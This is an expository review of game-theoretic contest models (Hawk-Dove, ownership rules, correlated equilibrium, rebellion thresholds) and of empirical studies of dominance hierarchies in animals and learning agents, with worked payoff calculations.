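# Conventions and dominance hierarchies among learning agents, and the costs of conflict

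## Contests, conventions and dominance hierarchies: the basic ideas

Two animals that repeatedly compete for food can fight over each piece or settle into a regular way of deciding who takes it. Two computer programs that have learned to collect the same item in a simulated world are in a similar position. Either side may lose more in a fight than it would gain from the item, so both have a reason to avoid fighting, but each still does better if it gets the item. Biologists have studied how animals settle such contests for about a century, beginning with the pecking order of hens, and philosophers and economists have studied the human counterparts. Computer scientists took up the question later. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) applied the biologists' definitions to programs that learn by trial and error.

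In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such a situation is a mixed-motive game, one in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Here both parties want to avoid the fight, but each wants the item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* uses a similar term, "conflictual coordination game", which also covers a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about what to do.

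### The Hawk-Dove game

Biologists call the standard model of a contest the Hawk-Dove game. Political scientists and economists usually call it Chicken, after two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each player chooses hawk, insisting on the prize and fighting for it if necessary, or dove, giving way to anyone who insists. The prize is worth V and an escalated fight costs C, with C larger than V. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* (Huang and Wu, 2022) uses payoffs that John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker published in 1976. The table shows one player's payoffs, first as formulas and then for V = 4 and C = 6.

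| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 4 |
| Player plays dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Two hawks are not in equilibrium, since either would do better by yielding (0 instead of −1). Two doves are not in equilibrium either, even though they share the 4 units evenly and no other outcome has a higher total. Against a dove, a player gets 4 by playing hawk and only 2 by playing dove, so each has a reason to switch to hawk, and if both switch, they fight. One hawk and one dove are in equilibrium, because the hawk already has the whole prize and the dove would get −1 instead of 0 by fighting back. There are two such equilibria, one with each player as the hawk.

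The difficulty arises when nothing indicates which player should take which role. Suppose each plays hawk with probability p. Against such an opponent, hawk earns −1 × p + 4 × (1 − p), or 4 − 5p, and dove earns 2 × (1 − p), or 2 − 2p. These are equal when p = 2/3 (in general, V/C). This is the third equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both players choose hawk in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of contests, and each of those fights destroys 6 units, so the average loss is 8/3 units per contest. The average total payoff is therefore 4 − 8/3 = 4/3 units, or 2/3 per player.

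In general, the average loss is V²/C, so it falls as the cost of a fight rises. If that cost doubles to 12, the players choose hawk only a third of the time, they fight in one contest out of nine, and the average loss halves. The loss is greatest when a fight costs barely more than the prize is worth, because the players then fight almost every time and lose nearly all of the prize's value. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that playing hawk every time is stable when the prize is worth more than the cost of a fight. Neither side then has a reason to yield. Their real examples of fatal fighting include newly emerged honeybee queens, at most one of which can inherit the colony.

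For animals the "choices" may come from natural selection, and biologists ask for slightly more than a Nash equilibrium. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant does better against it than it does against itself and if, where a mutant does equally well, the strategy beats the mutant's own score in encounters with that mutant. The two-thirds mixture passes. Against a pure hawk it earns −2/3, where a second hawk would earn −1; against a pure dove it earns 10/3, where a second dove would earn 2. So a population whose members cannot assign roles may stay at the wasteful mixture indefinitely. (Many accounts trace Hawk-Dove to the 1973 paper in which Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability. Leimar and McNamara correct this: that paper simulated a different contest, and its favoured strategy used dangerous force only in retaliation.)

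### Conventions

Now suppose that one of the two reliably insists and the other reliably yields. They never fight, and all 4 units go to someone. To do this, they need a rule that both can apply before the contest starts and that gives them opposite roles, such as "the owner keeps it", "the higher-ranked one takes it" or "we take turns". Such a rule is a convention, which is a shared pattern of behaviour that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do, although another pattern could have worked. A convention can be based on an arbitrary difference. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) randomly gave half the people in a Hawk-Dove experiment a red label and the other half a blue one, and a convention that favoured one colour developed.

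People can follow a convention without explicitly agreeing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits David Hume with the first systematic account. Hume gave the example of two men rowing a boat. They must pull together to move at all, and they do so without promising each other anything, because each has reason to keep the stroke as long as he expects the other to. Modern discussion starts from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says his account is arguably still the received view.

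Lewis's account suits contests less well than problems like which side of the road to drive on, where everybody mainly wants to do what everybody else does. One clause of Lewis's definition, as Smit quotes it, requires people to have roughly the same preferences about every combination of actions, but in Hawk-Dove the players have opposite preferences about who should yield. Another clause requires each person to want everyone to conform, provided that nearly everyone does, but a player whose part is to yield would much rather see its rival stop insisting. A convention in a contest therefore meets only the weaker condition in the definition above, which is the Nash condition that each party does better by keeping to its own part, given what the other does.

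### Dominance relationships and hierarchies

Biologists speak of a dominance relationship when two individuals meet repeatedly and the same one keeps yielding. In *The centennial of the pecking order*, Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) use a definition from an earlier review by Drews, in which the same individual consistently wins the pair's aggressive encounters and the loser's default response is to yield rather than escalate. Dominance in this sense is a property of a pair. A hen can dominate one neighbour and submit to another, so strength or bad temper does not by itself make her "dominant". A pair can also pass through a period of uncertainty and come out with the roles reversed, as Strauss and Shizuka (2022) describe in *The dynamics of dominance*.

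Rachum and colleagues measure dominance between programs by comparing how aggressive they are towards each other. An agent's aggressiveness towards a partner is the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk, and a dominance relationship exists when the two agents' aggressiveness differs by more than a chosen threshold. A pair in which one agent plays hawk in 90% of meetings and the other in 10% clearly qualifies, but a pair in which both play hawk two thirds of the time does not, even if they fight often.

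A dominance hierarchy is the set of all dominance relationships in a group. It is linear if it contains no cycles (such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A), so that one can rank the members from top to bottom. Three animals have three relationships, each of which can go either way, so there are eight possible hierarchies, six of them linear. Six animals have 15 relationships and 32,768 possible hierarchies, of which only 720 are linear. If coin tosses decided each relationship, a group of six would therefore form a linear hierarchy only about 2% of the time. Strauss and colleagues report that animal hierarchies contain fewer cycles than chance would produce.

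In some groups, many pairs have no settled dominance relationship. Huang and Wu describe despotism, in which one animal dominates all the others and the rest have no order among themselves. In a despotic group of five, four of the ten pairs are settled. If the other six pairs play the two-thirds mixture and every pair meets equally often, the average loss is 1.6 units per contest, compared with 8/3 with no hierarchy and zero with a linear one.

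### What a conflict costs

The Hawk-Dove game represents all the losses from a fight with a single number, C, but studies measure different parts of those losses. The cost of conflict is what a group loses compared with a peaceful division. It has three distinct parts: direct damage, lost time and opportunities, and the fights needed to settle who yields.

Direct damage means wounds, exhaustion and death or, in a program, the points lost to an attack. Biologists seldom have the ideal measure of damage, which is how much each contest shortened an animal's life and reduced its number of offspring. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* therefore relies on outward signs, such as whether rivals touch and whether they have weapons. Damage can also compound. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Leimar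 and Bshary (2022) simulated animals in which every injury reduced later fighting ability and raised the risk of death, and the weaker animals deteriorated faster with each fight.

Contests also take time that the parties could have spent feeding or collecting something else. The payoff table assumes that two doves lose no time because they divide the prize at once. If they instead posture until one gives up, each has an expected gain of zero under the war of attrition, the standard model of such waiting contests. Changing the dove-dove payoff from 2 to 0 raises the equilibrium share of hawk from 2/3 to 4/5 and lowers the players' average payoff to zero, so the losses from fighting and waiting cancel out the whole value of the prize.

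Still, duration is a poor measure of a contest's total cost. In the animal contests that *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* covers, total duration was only weakly related to energy spent and risk of injury. A single duration for the pair also doesn't show any difference between the winner's cost and the loser's.

The fights that first establish a ranking also cause damage. In Leimar and Bshary's simulated groups of eight, nearly all pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, and most of the damage occurred early in the season. These injuries are direct damage too, but they are counted separately because a group with a stable order suffers them only once, when the order forms. In the worked example, a pair loses 6 units in the one fight that settles their ranking. Each later contest saves 8/3 units on average, so the pair has recovered the loss by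 the third contest after the fight, but a pair that meets only once or twice more never does. Researchers who start measuring after the ranks have formed will miss this damage and underestimate the total losses under the hierarchy.

A convention can reduce a pair's total losses from conflict and still leave one member worse off, as Huang and Wu note for hierarchies generally. With V = 4 and C = 6, a subordinate that always yields gets 0 per contest, less than the 2/3 it would average with no convention, even though the pair together gains 8/3. The subordinate keeps yielding because fighting an opponent that will not back down brings −1. Taking turns would save the pair just as much and give each member an average of 2. In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, the animals at the bottom or in the middle of the order usually lost the most from conflict. Those at the bottom lost less when they could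 reproduce without winning contests and only the top animal gained from rank; they then mostly gave up competing early.

### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring more reward. In a simple rule from *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, an action's score is the total reward it has brought so far plus a constant, divided by one more than the number of times the learner has tried it. The learner mostly takes the action with the higher score and occasionally tries the other. If the constant is zero, a learner that has played hawk three times, for 4, −1 and −1, has a hawk score of 2/4. If it has also played dove twice, for 2 and 0, its dove score is 2/3, so it will probably play dove next. These learners do not recognise one another, so they can become more or less hawkish in general but cannot defer to one particular opponent.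 The agents of Rachum and colleagues do observe whom they are facing. Each has its own neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action, and each learns from its own experience and reward. Nobody instructs them to form ranks or increase the group's total reward. Agents like these, with no shared controller, are called independent learners.

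Recognition matters because it makes the two-thirds mixture unstable. If one agent happens to play hawk against a certain partner three quarters of the time, the partner now earns 0.5 by yielding and 0.25 by insisting. As the partner learns to yield, the first agent gains even more by insisting. A small accident can therefore grow into a lasting difference between two agents that began as equals.

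### Kinds of evidence

Game theorists can work out which patterns would hold once everybody followed them, but working out which of them will arise is much harder. People who observe hens, monkeys and humans see real ranks and injuries, but they rarely control who meets whom. If they find a stable order with little fighting, it could be that ranks reduce fighting or only that peaceful groups keep their ranks. Biologists who simulate animals can vary one cause at a time, such as differences in strength or winner and loser effects, but they must assume how animals learn. Winner and loser effects are the tendency of a past win or loss to make the next one more likely, even against a new opponent.

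Small repeated games are simple enough for researchers to give people and learning programs the same task. Simulated worlds, in which agents move about, gather resources and can attack each other, also capture the time and opportunities lost to conflict, which a two-by-two table leaves out, but the results then depend a good deal on what the researchers count as an attack. The newest studies use language-model agents, programs in which a large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, chooses the actions. That text includes a great deal of human writing about queues, rank and fair shares, so when several of these agents settle on taking turns, it can be hard to tell whether they worked out the convention between them or learned it in training.

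## Game theory: how ownership, rank or taking turns can settle a contest

When Maynard Smith and Price wrote their 1973 paper, many biologists believed that animals fight with restraint for the good of the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain how restraint benefits the individual animal, and their answer was the threat of retaliation. Leimar and McNamara think this idea probably came from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well.

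Retaliation explains why animals hold back, but not which of them gets the item. Two animals that both want it and both hold back still face a war of attrition. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) proposed a solution in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Real contestants usually differ in some way, such as which arrived first or which is bigger. If both can see the difference, it can decide the contest, even if it has no bearing on who would win a fight or who needs the item more.

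### The ownership rule

The standard example is the rule "insist if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder", which biologists call the bourgeois strategy. Suppose again that V = 4 and C = 6, and that every animal is the owner in half of its contests. The table shows what a newcomer earns in a population that follows the rule.

| Newcomer's strategy | As owner (opponent yields) | As intruder (opponent insists) | Average |
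|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership rule | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always hawk | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Always dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse rule | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

In a population that follows the ownership rule, a rare mutant gets the highest available payoff in each role by following the rule too, and strictly less by taking the other action. Randomising doesn't help either. A mutant that plays hawk two thirds of the time averages 4/3, which is less than it would get by following the rule. No rare mutant can spread, so the rule is evolutionarily stable.

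The ownership rule can also replace the wasteful mixture. In a population where everyone plays hawk two thirds of the time, every strategy earns 2/3, so the first few followers of the rule do no worse than the rest. Followers average 2 against each other, while a mixer averages only 4/3 against a follower. The mixture, which is stable when nothing distinguishes the contestants, therefore becomes unstable once they can see who came first.

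It is harder to establish whether animals use ownership in this way, because owners may also be stronger or have more to lose. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which Hans Kummer put a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When the second male was let in, he avoided a conflict. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, and again the latecomer left the first male alone. Strength can't explain both results, though the first male may have valued the female slightly more after his efforts to win her over.

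A better-known case has not held up. Male speckled wood butterflies occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When an experimenter netted a patch's owner and released him after another male had moved in, the new owner won every time. Leimar and McNamara report that, in later observations, a male who had left briefly usually recaptured his patch, and that males in a cage experiment persisted longer where they had recently met females. They conclude that owners generally win because they fight better or want the territory more.

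### The reverse rule

The proof doesn't depend on what "owner" means. If every owner yields and every intruder insists, followers of the rule again average 2, an always-hawk invader 1.5 and an always-dove invader 1. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, remark that "the player who is facing the sun plays dove" would work equally well. The calculation shows that a rule can last once everyone follows it, but doesn't determine which rule that will be.

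Even a difference in strength doesn't always remove the ambiguity. Suppose the stronger animal wins a fight with probability x, and everyone follows the odd rule that the stronger one yields. A strong animal that insists anyway earns 4x − 6(1 − x) on average, which is positive only if x is above 0.6, so the rule is stable if the stronger animal wins 55% of fights. If losing costs 12 instead of 6, the rule is stable up to 75%. Maynard Smith and Parker call such rules paradoxical and doubt that they occur in nature. One of their reasons is that a paradoxical rule is harder to establish. They show that in waiting contests where one side values the prize more, a mutant favouring that side can spread in a population that ignores the difference, but a mutant favouring the other side cannot.

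How the rule gets started matters for people too. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, consider house buyers and sellers who can each insist on a good price or give way. In most earlier models, whichever action earns more becomes more common within each group, and almost any starting point leads to a convention in which one side always insists and the other always yields. Two laboratory experiments found the same result, but their participants could see on screen exactly what each action would earn. The three economists observe that in real housing markets, buyers and sellers often split the gains fairly evenly and often fail to agree.

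Their explanation is that newcomers see only a few earlier deals. With V = 4 and C = 6, insisting is the better choice if fewer than two thirds of the other side insist. Suppose nearly all buyers insist and nearly all sellers yield. A new seller who has watched two buyers and seen one of them yield will estimate that half of all buyers yield, and so will insist. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that such misjudgements can move a population from the convention to a lasting state in which both sides often insist, under conditions that include a mixture of smaller and larger samples and a ratio V/C that isn't too close to one half. They suggest testing this with participants who see only their own opponent's behaviour, as most learning programs do.

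### Correlated equilibrium and Selten's result

Ownership, rank and turn-taking all work by giving the two players opposite roles. The economist Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium generalizes this idea. In it, an imaginary referee draws a pair of actions, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player only its own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying, given what it can infer from its own instruction about the other's. Under the ownership rule, the referee picks hawk-dove or dove-hawk with equal probability. Under a fixed rank, the referee always picks the same one of these pairs. The two-thirds mixture is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the referee draws each player's action independently.

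Private instructions also allow arrangements that no public label could produce. For example, the referee could pick hawk-dove and dove-hawk with probability 0.4 each, and tell both players to yield with probability 0.2. A player told to yield works out that the other was told to insist with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. At that probability, insisting and yielding have the same expected payoff, so the player has no reason to disobey. If the referee told both to yield any more often, a player told to yield would do better by insisting.

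Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without an actual referee. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that they must do so if it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected payoff and if their beliefs differ only because they have different information. The second condition is demanding. It fails, for example, when two drivers with the same evidence are each certain that the other will swerve, so neither swerves and they crash.

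The key theorem for biology is Reinhard Selten's, from 1980. *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, a reprint of the original article) shows that when two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy can't involve randomising. If owners played hawk only part of the time, hawk and dove would have to work equally well for them. A mutant that always plays hawk as owner, and otherwise behaves like everyone else, would then do as well as everyone else. When there are no roles, a mutant that always plays hawk does badly against its own kind, which keeps the two-thirds mixture stable. But when there are roles, two mutants never meet as owners, because one of them is the intruder and behaves like any other intruder. Selection therefore doesn't remove the mutant, and the randomising rule isn't stable. The result holds even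 if the animals have incomplete information about the opponent's role.

*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* connects the two lines of work. In Selten's model, where the roles themselves don't affect the payoffs, the stable outcomes are exactly the correlated equilibria that are symmetric (both players are equally likely to get either part) and strict (disobeying always lowers a player's payoff). The ownership rule meets both conditions. A rank order between two particular animals is not symmetric, since one of them always gets the better part. "Insist if ranked higher" can still be stable in a whole population, provided that animals following the rule are as likely to rank high as low, though that equal chance doesn't help an animal that already knows it ranks low.

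### Rank as the visible difference

Rank can settle contests only if the animals recognise one another or carry some visible sign of rank. An intruder can usually tell that it is an intruder, but it can't see its rank in the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker left dominance hierarchies out of their theory because a low-ranking animal's retreat probably depends on earlier meetings with the same opponent, and their model didn't include memory of such meetings.

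When visible signs settle contests, animals can gain by bluffing. Suppose size settles contests and animals of equal size play the two-thirds mixture. A mutant grows a mane that makes it look one size larger, but still behaves according to its real size. Its equals now yield to it, so it averages 10/3 against them instead of 2/3. Larger animals mistake it for an equal and sometimes yield, so it averages 2/3 against them instead of 0. It never fights. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, this cautious kind of bluffer can always spread until other animals learn to tell a mane from real size.

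Recognising individuals avoids that trick but requires memory. If each of six agents keeps a record of all five others, the group needs 30 records. Huang and Wu show that six are enough. The agent ranked third remembers only the two above it, yields to them and insists against everyone else. The agent ranked fourth remembers only the two below it, insists against them and yields to everyone else. Those ranked second and fifth need one record each, and the top and bottom agents need none. In general, no agent in a group of N has to remember more than N/2 − 1 others, rounded up. The saving depends on a closed group, because an agent treats everyone it doesn't remember alike, so the top agents of two groups will fight if they meet.

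With less memory than that, some pairs stay unsettled. For six agents that can each remember only one other, the best order Huang and Wu found is despotism, in which one agent dominates the other five. This settles five of the 15 pairs and, if all pairs meet equally often, leaves an average loss of about 1.8 units per contest. Seven agents that can each remember two others do best with a top agent, a bottom agent and five equals in between. Huang and Wu checked these small groups by computer and conjecture that the three-layer pattern extends to larger groups.

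Huang and Wu assume the order of ranks from the start. They also select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, arguing that groups with efficient structures outcompete other groups, but this gives a low-ranking individual no reason of its own to comply. They acknowledge that the model also fails to explain why cycles are rare in nature. Five agents with a single memory each can settle all ten pairs if three of them form a cycle, whereas despotism settles only four, so on efficiency alone cycles should be common in small groups with poor memories.

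### Rank and turn-taking over many rounds

Two parties that expect to meet many times can also take turns. Over 100 contests, each gets 200 units, whereas a fixed rank gives all 400 to one party. Turn-taking is stable without threats, because a party that insists out of turn gets −1 instead of 0. Splitting every item evenly would also give each party 200, but this lasts only if the parties expect retaliation.

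Turn-taking requires more record-keeping than rank, however. A rank can stay the same for years, but a turn changes after every contest, and a group of six that alternates pair by pair must keep 15 separate counts up to date. If one party loses count, both may believe it is their turn and fight. Next time, both believe it is the other's turn and yield. They continue to alternate between fighting and yielding until one of them breaks the pattern, and meanwhile the pair averages a combined 1 unit per contest instead of 4. A mistake about rank in one contest needn't affect the next. An outside signal that both can see, such as odd and even days, would remove the problem for turn-taking.

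Turn-taking also depends on the two parties meeting again. If they meet only once, the one that yields first has lost, and turn-taking has the same result as rank. Animals can take turns to some extent. Leimar and McNamara mention an experiment in which pairs of rats learned to take turns sitting on a platform so that the other could feed without getting a shock. Turn-taking and rank are also both available to language models in MAD Chairs, a game about scarce seats.

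### When a subordinate should rebel

A subordinate that does best to yield in any single contest might still accept some losses now in order to reverse the relationship. Suppose it fights n times, at an average of −1 each. With probability q the dominant party then gives up, and the rebel takes 4 units in every remaining contest out of a total of H. If the rebellion fails, the rebel goes back to yielding and earns nothing more. Rebellion pays if

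−n + 4q(H − n) > 0, or q > n / (4(H − n)).

With H = 100 and n = 10, q has to exceed 10/360, or about 2.8%, so a subordinate that expects a 3% chance of success should still try.

The threshold rises quickly in less favourable circumstances. If only 20 contests remain in total, q must exceed 25%, and if only 12 remain, even certain success would not make fighting worthwhile. The figure of −1 per fight also assumes equal strength. A subordinate that wins only 30% of fights loses an average of 3 units in each, which raises the threshold for H = 100 to 8.3%. If an equally strong subordinate could earn 1 unit elsewhere during each contest it avoids, each fight leaves it 2 units worse off on average and victory gains it only 3, so the threshold for H = 100 is 7.4%.

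The weak point of the calculation is q, which depends on the dominant party's own reasoning. Once the rebel has started to fight, the dominant party faces the same choice as the rebel: −1 for another fight, 0 for yielding, and 4 in each later contest if the other gives up. Its past rank doesn't change these payoffs. The shared expectation that it will hold out longer protects it, and it may have good reason to hold out if other subordinates are watching. If that expectation disappears, the pair is back in a war of attrition.

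By the same reasoning, turn-taking is harder to overturn than a fixed rank. A party that wants to turn alternation into dominance can gain only in the 50 contests where it would otherwise yield. If it fights in ten of those, and its partner keeps yielding in the other 50, it needs q above 10/160, or 6.25%, more than twice what a subordinate needs under a fixed rank.

### Fights worth having, disputed roles and nothing to lose

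All these conventions require that the cost of a fight, C, exceed the value of the prize, V. With V = 8 and C = 6, followers of the ownership rule average 4 against one another, but an always-hawk invader averages 4.5 against them, so respect for owners collapses. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, similarly argue that the fight animals hold in reserve must be damaging enough to deter a challenge. They add that where everyone follows the rule, the animals normally never show how they would fight, so a threat that has become empty could go unnoticed for a long time.

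Disputed roles can lead to damaging fights even when V is less than C. In an experiment that Maynard Smith and Parker report, Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day. Because each had been the owner, they fought a long and damaging contest. The ownership rule still works when mistakes about roles are occasional. If each contestant independently mistakes its role one time in ten, both insist in 9% of contests and the average loss is 0.54 units, still far below the 8/3 of the mixture. The rule breaks down when the error rate passes about 21%, because an animal that believes it is the intruder then meets a yielding opponent often enough to make insisting worthwhile.

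Contestants that can't see a difference in advance may discover one as they fight. Maynard Smith and Parker also analyzed a contest fought in rounds, like rams butting heads, with a prize worth 10 and losses that start at 1 and double each round. If the stronger animal wins at least 95% of rounds, the stable strategy is to retreat after losing one round. If it wins 70%, animals retreat after losing the third round. If the animals are equally matched, 28% retreat after losing one round and 72% go on to the fourth.

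*The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) raises the objection that bears most directly on rank. Grafen argued that V and C are not fixed, because both depend on what everyone else does. If everyone respects owners, a territory is worth more, since its holder will keep it. Losing a fight costs less, since an intruder that obeys the rule has little to look forward to anyway. Suppose an animal that gives way has a future worth F, and losing a fight means certain death. At even odds, fighting for a prize worth 4 brings (4 + F)/2 on average, which is more than the F from giving way whenever F is below 4. An animal that can breed only on a territory, and will probably never find a vacant one, has an F close to zero and should fight, which Grafen calls the desperado effect.

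Grafen's argument applies to any difference that condemns some individuals to lose for the rest of their lives, which he calls a divisive asymmetry. Adult size is one, if only winners reproduce. Age is not, because the young who yield now can win when they are old, so they have a reason to stay alive. A rule that the young win would fail, because the old would have nothing left to lose by fighting. Grafen also doubted that field records of owners winning are strong evidence that intruders respect ownership. An intruder looking for a weak owner will approach many territories and withdraw from most of them, so an observer will record many apparent acts of respect and few of the serious fights.

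Kokko and colleagues replied that an owner about to lose its only territory is desperate too. They also built Grafen's feedback into a full model. In it, animals without a territory either wait for a vacancy or challenge owners, and the loser of a fight dies with a fixed probability. Frequent fighting therefore leaves fewer competitors, which makes waiting more attractive. Full respect for owners is stable if fights are risky and owners often die from causes other than fighting. If owners live long, and animals without a territory die young and rarely come across a territory, everyone fights, much as Grafen expected. In an intermediate stable state, owners always defend and intruders sometimes challenge them. The reverse rule is still possible whenever full respect is, but a population that starts out fighting over everything most likely ends up respecting owners at least partly.

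The objection's force against dominance hierarchies depends on what the lowest-ranked individuals can expect. A subordinate that still gets some food or some offspring has a reason to avoid injury. So does one that will move up when those above it die, because its rank then works like age. Under turn-taking, nobody is a permanent loser. The desperado effect is strongest in a fixed order whose top members take everything. If losing a fight leaves a rebel there no worse off, rebelling can be worthwhile even with less than a 2.8% chance of success.

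## Animal and human groups: whether stable ranks reduce fighting

In the theory of contests, two animals stop fighting as soon as one of them reliably yields. To test this in real groups, researchers have to show that the animals have ranks, that they fight less once the ranks have settled, and that the settled ranks are the reason. Observation alone can show the first two, but to show the third, researchers have to disturb the ranks, keep everything else the same and see whether fighting increases. Few experiments come close to this, and the most detailed one removed something other than rank.

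### Pecking orders

The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the pecking order of domestic chickens in 1922 and reported similar organisation in wild and tame ducks a year later. Masure and Allee (1934), in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, summarise the pecking order he described as one in which the highest bird pecks others and none of them pecks it back. Observers have to tell the birds apart to record this, and Allee (1936), in *Analytical Studies of Group Behavior in Birds*, credited easier ways of marking individuals with much of the new knowledge about flocks.

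Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, show how researchers infer ranks from pecks. In one of their groups, four hens that had just met traded attacks for about 20 minutes. The counterattacks then stopped, came back between the 80th and 120th minutes, and stopped again. Researchers usually pick a long stretch with few or no counterattacks (here, three hours) and count who pecked whom. One hen dominates another if she made all or most of the pair's attacks. By this method, the four hens had a linear hierarchy.

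Looking only at a quiet stretch makes the order seem more settled than it was. The same group switched between linear and non-linear orders five times on the first day and four times on the second. About half of the 14 groups had a cycle at some point during 12 hours of observation. How much this matters depends on the definition of dominance. Chase and Lindquist's model updates the order after every attack, so a single peck from the third-ranked hen at the top one creates a cycle, even if it never happens again. Under the usual definition, the loser yields by default, so a dominance relationship can persist despite an occasional peck like that.

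A linear order among four animals is also weak evidence, because it often arises by chance. If coin tosses decided all six relationships, the hierarchy would be linear 37.5% of the time (24 of 64 possible hierarchies), compared with 2% for a group of six. The speed at which cycles disappear is more informative. In the hen studies behind Chase and Lindquist's model, cycles turned into linear arrangements at a much higher rate than the reverse.

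Linear hierarchies are common in groups of up to about eight or ten members. They are found in some insects and reptiles and in many fish, birds and mammals, including human children. Chase and Lindquist exclude elephants, hyenas and dolphins from their argument, because alliances make their hierarchies too complex to describe as linear.

### Fish that met twice

If ranks only reflected strength, the same animals would form the same order every time. Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002), in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*, tested this with cichlids, a family of freshwater fish. They put two fish together until one dominated the other, separated them for two weeks, long enough for them to forget each other, and then reunited them. Chase and Lindquist report that the same fish dominated both times in 94% of pairs.

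The researchers then did the same with groups of four. The same fish dominated at both meetings in only 75% of pairs, and 27% of the groups formed the same order again. If each of a group's six pairs had independently kept its earlier result 94% of the time, as isolated pairs did, about 69% of groups would have repeated all six results.

Strength, or some other lasting difference between the fish, still affected the ranks. Two unrelated linear orders of four animals match only one time in 24, or about 4%, so a 27% match rate is well above chance. But something that happened within the group also affected the ranks, and a loser effect doesn't easily explain it. In an experiment with a cichlid species that showed no winner effect, fish that had just lost a contest lost 87% of their next contests in isolated pairs but only 59% in groups of four, which wasn't significantly different from chance.

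This means that a fish's rank may not match its strength. A fish may yield this month to a group-mate it dominated last month. If such a pair stops fighting anyway, the reason can't simply be that the weaker fish recognises a stronger opponent.

### Fighting after the ranks have settled

When two crayfish of similar size meet, they may fight with increasing force until one withdraws. Afterwards the loser avoids the winner and doesn't contest food or shelter, and their meetings become much more peaceful. In Chase and Lindquist's group of hens, the counterattacks stopped, but the higher-ranked hens kept pecking the lower-ranked ones during the quiet three hours. The researchers worked out the ranks from those pecks.

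The basic Hawk-Dove game doesn't predict these one-sided attacks. A hawk facing a dove takes the prize without attacking, so a dominant animal gains nothing by pecking a subordinate that would have yielded anyway. One possible explanation is that regular attacks deter rebellion by making a subordinate think the dominant animal is unlikely to give up.

Animals don't all spread these attacks in the same way. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, analysed existing records of aggression from 172 groups of animals, covering 85 species. They looked for three patterns:

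| Pattern | Whom an animal mostly attacks | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Downward heuristic | Any lower-ranked animal, without preference | 77% |
| Close competitors | Those ranked just below it | 13% |
| Bullying | Those ranked far below it | 9% |

One group fitted none of the patterns. To classify the rest, Hobson and colleagues simulated each group many times. In the simulations, every animal attacked lower-ranked opponents indiscriminately, with varying amounts of random aggression mixed in. A group counted as close competitors or bullying only if its real attacks were concentrated in a way the simulations couldn't produce. The 77% is therefore the share of groups whose data the simplest rule can explain, and some of those animals may be more selective than the method can detect.

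Different groups of the same species sometimes showed different patterns, and neither group size nor captivity consistently explained which one a group followed. Hobson and colleagues argue that the two selective patterns require information about rank. They simulated groups of ten in which each animal kept track only of its own wins and losses, without knowing whom it had fought. With realistic winner and loser effects, bullying appeared in at most 2.3% of these groups and the close-competitors pattern in at most 1.8%. Animals could get information about rank from a visible signal, without reasoning about it. The records come disproportionately from birds and primates.

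These patterns describe whom animals attack, not how much they fight. A bullying group and a close-competitors group could have the same number of attacks but very different injuries, because an animal far down the order is unlikely to fight back, while a close rival might.

Dehnen, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Costs dictate strategic investment in dominance interactions*, followed two wild groups of vulturine guineafowl in Kenya, with 23 and 29 males, from September 2019 to February 2021 and recorded how the males treated one another. They classed chasing another bird or grabbing it by the feathers as high-cost attacks, and pecking it, displacing it from its spot or gaping at it as low-cost ones. Three of the researchers sorted the behaviours independently and agreed on all of them.

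Males aimed their most demanding attacks disproportionately at males one to three ranks below them, and less demanding ones at those further down. Only about a quarter of the pairs of males in the smaller group, and a fifth in the larger one, were that close in rank. The hierarchy was steep even between neighbours, with the higher-ranked bird winning about 90% of their interactions. So the males put the most effort into attacking opponents they would usually beat, but who were the most likely to overtake them.

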